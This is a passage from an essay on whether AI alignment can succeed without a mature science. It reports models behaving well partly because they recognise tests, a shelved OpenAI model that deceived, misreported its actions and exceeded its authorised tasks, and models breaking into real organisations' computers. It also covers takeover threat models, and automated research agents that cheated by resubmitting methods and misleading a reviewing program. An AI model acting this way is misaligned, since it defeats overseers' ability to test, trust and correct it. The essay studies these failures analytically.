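Some developers now use these tools on the models they sell. Anthropic described one such use in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic reported that it had looked inside the model for signs that it recognized when it was being tested. Representations of fake or suspicious situations had become stronger during training, and when researchers suppressed them, the model in some cases behaved worse. Its good conduct in tests therefore seems to have depended partly on knowing, in some sense, that it was being tested. Studying only its answers would not have shown this as directly. The word lists of the J-lens, described earlier, have since served a similar purpose.

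The most consequential decision of this kind so far came from tests of behavior. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, did not always report accurately what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify publicly.

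Details in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* suggest a possible reason for the regression. The new model was better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to stopping too early, which OpenAI calls laziness. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Training a model to be more persistent may also make it more willing to ignore limits, much as Hunter and colleagues found that training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests. But this is only a guess, since OpenAI still had to investigate the cause.

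This case supports both sides. The tests revealed a serious fault in a model's conduct, and OpenAI abandoned a launch because of it. However, the company found the fault only after it had built the model, and at the time of the announcement it could not explain how its training had produced the fault. By contrast, it had forecast GPT-4's loss when that model's training had barely begun.

### Whether detection and correction are enough

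No one has yet derived a model's goals from its architecture, data and training objective. The forecasts that come closest rely on measurements of a similar model or of data whose effects are already familiar.

An optimist can answer that developers only need to notice a bad trait in time and remove it, which they can do without a derivation. Both steps now seem possible in some cases. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, almost no misalignment remained. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with code. If a model's character depends on a small number of features, and a little good data can reset them, then developers may be able to keep a model aligned by correcting problems as they appear, without having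 to get a single calculation right in advance.

Correction is less dependable than this suggests. Rao and colleagues also saw a misaligned model recover after about 40 good examples, and at first it seemed to resist being misaligned again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent speed of recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tried to prevent misalignment by holding certain internal features in place during fine-tuning. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with further training. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treatment hid the misalignment from the standard tests, which the model passed even though it still misbehaved when a prompt resembled its original training.

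Pessimists worry that traits measured today may not persist in far more capable systems with new options, and better tools for current models would not answer that worry. Emergent misalignment offers some evidence against it. Models trained to write insecure Python code can also express hostile opinions about humanity, which shows that a bad trait can spread to subjects far from the training data and suggests that a good one might too.

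But Li and colleagues found that the effect weakened as questions moved further from the training data. They measured this only for bad traits. If good conduct weakens in the same way, it would be weakest in the unfamiliar situations that pessimists care about most. Researchers could test this today by training models to be unusually honest or considerate and measuring how quickly the effect weakens across ordinary questions increasingly unlike the training data. They could not test situations that only a much more capable system would face.

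## Whether alignment needs a mature science first, and whether one can come in time

Suppose the skeptics are right that nobody can yet derive a model's goals from its training. It takes several further steps to conclude that attempts to align a superintelligence will fail. Written out, the premises are:

1. The alignment of a superintelligence has to work on the first attempt that matters.
2. Developers therefore cannot rely on trial and error, which is how people made most other technologies safe.
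3. Only a mature theory can take the place of trial and error.
4. No such theory will exist by the time somebody builds a superintelligence.

The science's immaturity is directly relevant only to the last premise. Someone could reject any of the other premises and still agree that deep learning is mostly alchemy.

### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, describe a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed, so developers can correct their mistakes. After it, any attempt by the AI to kill everyone would succeed. Developers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it.

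*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the idea of a first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between AIs that developers can control and AIs that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where the AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can observe and correct problems.

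Gradual growth would give developers more practice, but it doesn't refute the premise. Even if AIs gained power slowly, there could still be a first time when one was sure to win, and a system waiting for that moment would have behaved well until then. How much the practice helps depends on whether misaligned systems reveal themselves early, and some might. An AI that expected a stronger rival to replace it could try to win despite poor odds, and one that overestimated its chances would reveal itself. Several years of work with AIs about as capable as people would therefore make the premise less frightening, even if it remained true.

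Alignment has to work for every later system as well as the first. If each of a hundred systems independently has a 99 percent chance of never attempting a takeover, the chance that none ever attempts one is about 37 percent. But the risks may not be independent, because early systems might help people guard against later ones.

### Soares's three obstacles

Soares thinks the prospects are poor even if people set out to build the science, partly because he suspects it would make AI more powerful before it made AI safe. He expects a detailed look inside a language model to reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks. Anyone who untangled that mess to redirect the AI's aims would also see where the AI is inefficient or works against itself, and he guesses that those faults are easier to find than a way to redirect its aims.

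The record so far mostly supports him. µP reduced the compute needed to tune large models, and the discovery of induction heads helped engineers improve an alternative to the transformer. Hoogland's point that alignment techniques are ordinary training techniques with different data is another reason to expect this. Developers use reinforcement learning both to teach a model to reason, by automatically checking its mathematical answers, and to make it a better-behaved assistant, by rewarding responses people prefer. A deeper understanding of how training data shapes a network would improve both. The overlap isn't complete, though. The discovery of the toxic persona feature helps developers suppress malicious behavior but has no obvious use in making a model better at mathematics.

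Another obstacle is that officials could not tell real solutions from fake ones. Soares imagines that the world has halted AI development and must decide who may proceed. If the science were mature, several teams would have shown their understanding, for example by writing small programs by hand that do things only trained networks can do now, or by predicting strange failures before anyone had seen them. Officials could then compare the teams' theories. Without such a science, one company would tell them that its model rarely says bad words, another that its model cannot yet deceive people, and a third that its AIs will report one another. The correct answer might be that nobody understands these systems well enough to continue, but license applicants would have little reason to say so.

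The remaining obstacle is that even a good theory may fail the first time people rely on it in new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed many tests and is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit, but it would misdirect a spacecraft traveling close to the speed of light. This is one reason Soares would give the first powerful AI the most limited task that would be enough.

This obstacle makes the third premise less plausible. If even a mature theory can fail on its first real use, it can't fully replace trial and error, and the choice is between larger and smaller risks. Soares takes this as a further reason for pessimism. He mainly recommends stopping and finding another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers, and treats "make AI a science again" as a fallback.

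### Engineering before theory

LeCun's reply to Rahimi, that engineering usually comes before theory, also counts against the third premise. Hoogland uses the same steam-engine example but emphasizes the harm done before the theory arrived. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. Parliament set up a committee, which recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. The theory that explained the engines came decades later. Hoogland compares the safety valves to the guardrails on today's AI systems and the pressure tests to tests for dangerous capabilities, but he doubts that testing alone will be enough in the long run.

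Theory alone did not make boilers safe either. Thermodynamics was about fifteen years old in 1865, when the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. Explosions became rare largely because insurers and governments imposed inspections and construction codes, which engineers based on long experience of accidents. This suggests that people can make a dangerous technology much safer without a complete theory. But they could learn from each explosion only because it left plenty of people alive to do so, and if the first premise is right, this would not be true of a superintelligence.

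The Wright brothers are a better model for cautious developers. When they found that the published data on lift was unreliable, they built a wind tunnel, tested about two hundred wing shapes, and made roughly a thousand glides before adding an engine. They had no mature theory of lift, but they weren't guessing. Rahimi and Recht asked machine-learning researchers to experiment in much the same way. This approach worked for the Wrights partly because a wing behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. A language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed that recognition.

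### Partial understanding and testing

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* treats misaligned AI as a serious risk but rejects the view that we are doomed if transformative AI arrives before anyone knows how to align it. A more hopeful view is that partial understanding and heavy testing could each cover some of the other's gaps.

Barnett and colleagues are more confident than this. They write that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them, without finding a single solution to alignment. They also say that the book lacks evidence, even in its online appendix. The appendix lists six kinds of misconduct as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. They answer that all of these are recognizably human, and rare.

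They have a good point about the word "alien", but it is not very reassuring because, as a reader of their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another reader defended arguing from logic, because some dangerous behavior cannot appear until models are capable enough to carry it out. This is a reasonable defense of the first premise, which follows largely from what it means for an AI to be powerful enough to win. It supports the third and fourth premises much less, because they are claims about what engineers can achieve and how quickly, and those need evidence.

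Recent experience with testing is mixed. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' computers during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests aimed at this behavior, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. Like the engineers of 1817, the company learned from a survivable accident and improved its tests.

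### The timetables

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could develop a mature science and then solve alignment, but that humanity is "nowhere near close", so their case depends on how much time there is. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that intelligence has some general structure, because people with more or less the same genes first chipped handaxes and later designed nuclear reactors, without needing a new specialized brain area for each task. The companion also counts some existing results as progress, such as precise mathematical accounts of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

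Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to solve their ten open problems within a decade of April 2026. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" in five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

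In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Other forecasts are much slower. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was demanding, requiring an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

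| Aim or forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| Interpretability that reliably detects most model problems (Anthropic's goal) | 2027 |
| An "MRI for AI" (Amodei) | 2030–2035 |
| Solutions to the ten problems of learning mechanics (Simon and colleagues) | by 2036 |
| A "country of geniuses" (Amodei, earliest dates) | 2026 or 2027 |
| An automated AI researcher (OpenAI's goal) | March 2028 |
| AGI by the demanding definition (median expert) | 2050 |

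If the fast forecasts for AI are right, the science will arrive after very powerful AI, even by its advocates' estimates. Amodei acknowledges this and calls the situation a race. He hopes that export controls on chips will give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to improve interpretability. But by his dates, a working "MRI for AI" would come at least three years after the earliest arrival of very powerful AI. If the slow forecast is right, researchers would have more than a decade to spare after solving the ten problems.

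None of these dates is very reliable. Companies set goals partly for publicity, and an automated researcher need not be a superintelligence. As for the slower forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Anthropic's goal for 2027 looks hard to meet, since the company still says it is challenging to find the most worrying behaviors before release.

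The ten problems also cover less than alignment needs. They include predicting the exponents in scaling laws, describing natural data, defining features precisely, and explaining why some optimizers work better than others. None of them is about what goals a network will acquire. The closest one is whether networks favor some precise kind of simplicity among the functions that achieve a low loss. An answer might help explain why the CoinRun agents learned to run to the right rather than to reach the coin, when either would have earned the same reward. Even if researchers solved all ten problems on schedule, most of the work on goals could remain.

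### Automated alignment research

AI might shorten the wait by doing some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether language models could help alignment research keep up with the models' own progress. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that they outperformed human researchers.

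A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems that already have public benchmarks, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. They never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

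closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.40 to 0.85 would therefore close 75 percent of the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which penalizes methods that do well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. If a method closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average would be 57 percent, but the geometric mean would be only 40 percent.

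The agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. Their methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20 percent.

That contrast makes the human researchers look worse than they were. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude's figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also ran thirty trials in which the agents started from a human idea, and these did no better than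 thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

The most ambitious test used a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, while the released model closed 72 percent. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of automated audit that produced this score, and the score covered only the ten chosen problems. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

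These results show that AI can speed up alignment engineering when there is a score to improve, but they show much less about whether it can speed up the science. The agents mostly refined published techniques. On flattery, for example, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Rahimi and Recht complained about researchers who try things until a benchmark score goes up, and these agents do that faster and more cheaply than people can. A method found this way may work well without anyone knowing why it works or when it will fail.

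### Checking the work

Some of the agents also cheated. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning, where the intention to cheat was usually visible, caught 39 cases among 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that later agents might.

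In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) argue that even agents with no hidden agenda could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new system is safe. They point out that alignment research includes many questions that have no clear test of a right answer and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such question is what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much more capable successor. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right to them, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes will be ones people miss.

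Combining many results is also hard because their errors may be related. Suppose five tests would each miss a scheming AI one time in five. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 3,125 times. But if there is a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw makes all five fail, they will all miss it at least once in 20 times. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share flaws. In physics, later experiments eventually corrected such errors, including the idea that light travels through an invisible ether. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, because they might discover the error only after someone had deployed a dangerous system.

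Chen and colleagues largely accept this objection, which is partly why they chose problems with benchmarks. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Soares had also predicted that alignment would lag behind capability, but for a different reason. Automated research could widen this gap by speeding up whatever work is easiest to score.

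Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on research that people can check and hope the skill carries over to research that people can't check. Or they could break hard questions into parts that people can judge. Both are unsolved research problems. Simon and colleagues expect the main breakthroughs in theory to come from human scientists working with AI, and argue that a theory people can read would help them oversee AI.

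Much of learning mechanics is well suited to a partnership between people and AI because people can test the AI's results. For example, if an AI derives a scaling exponent for a new dataset, people can train some models to check it. They have no comparable experiment for checking an AI's conclusion that a model has no hidden goal.
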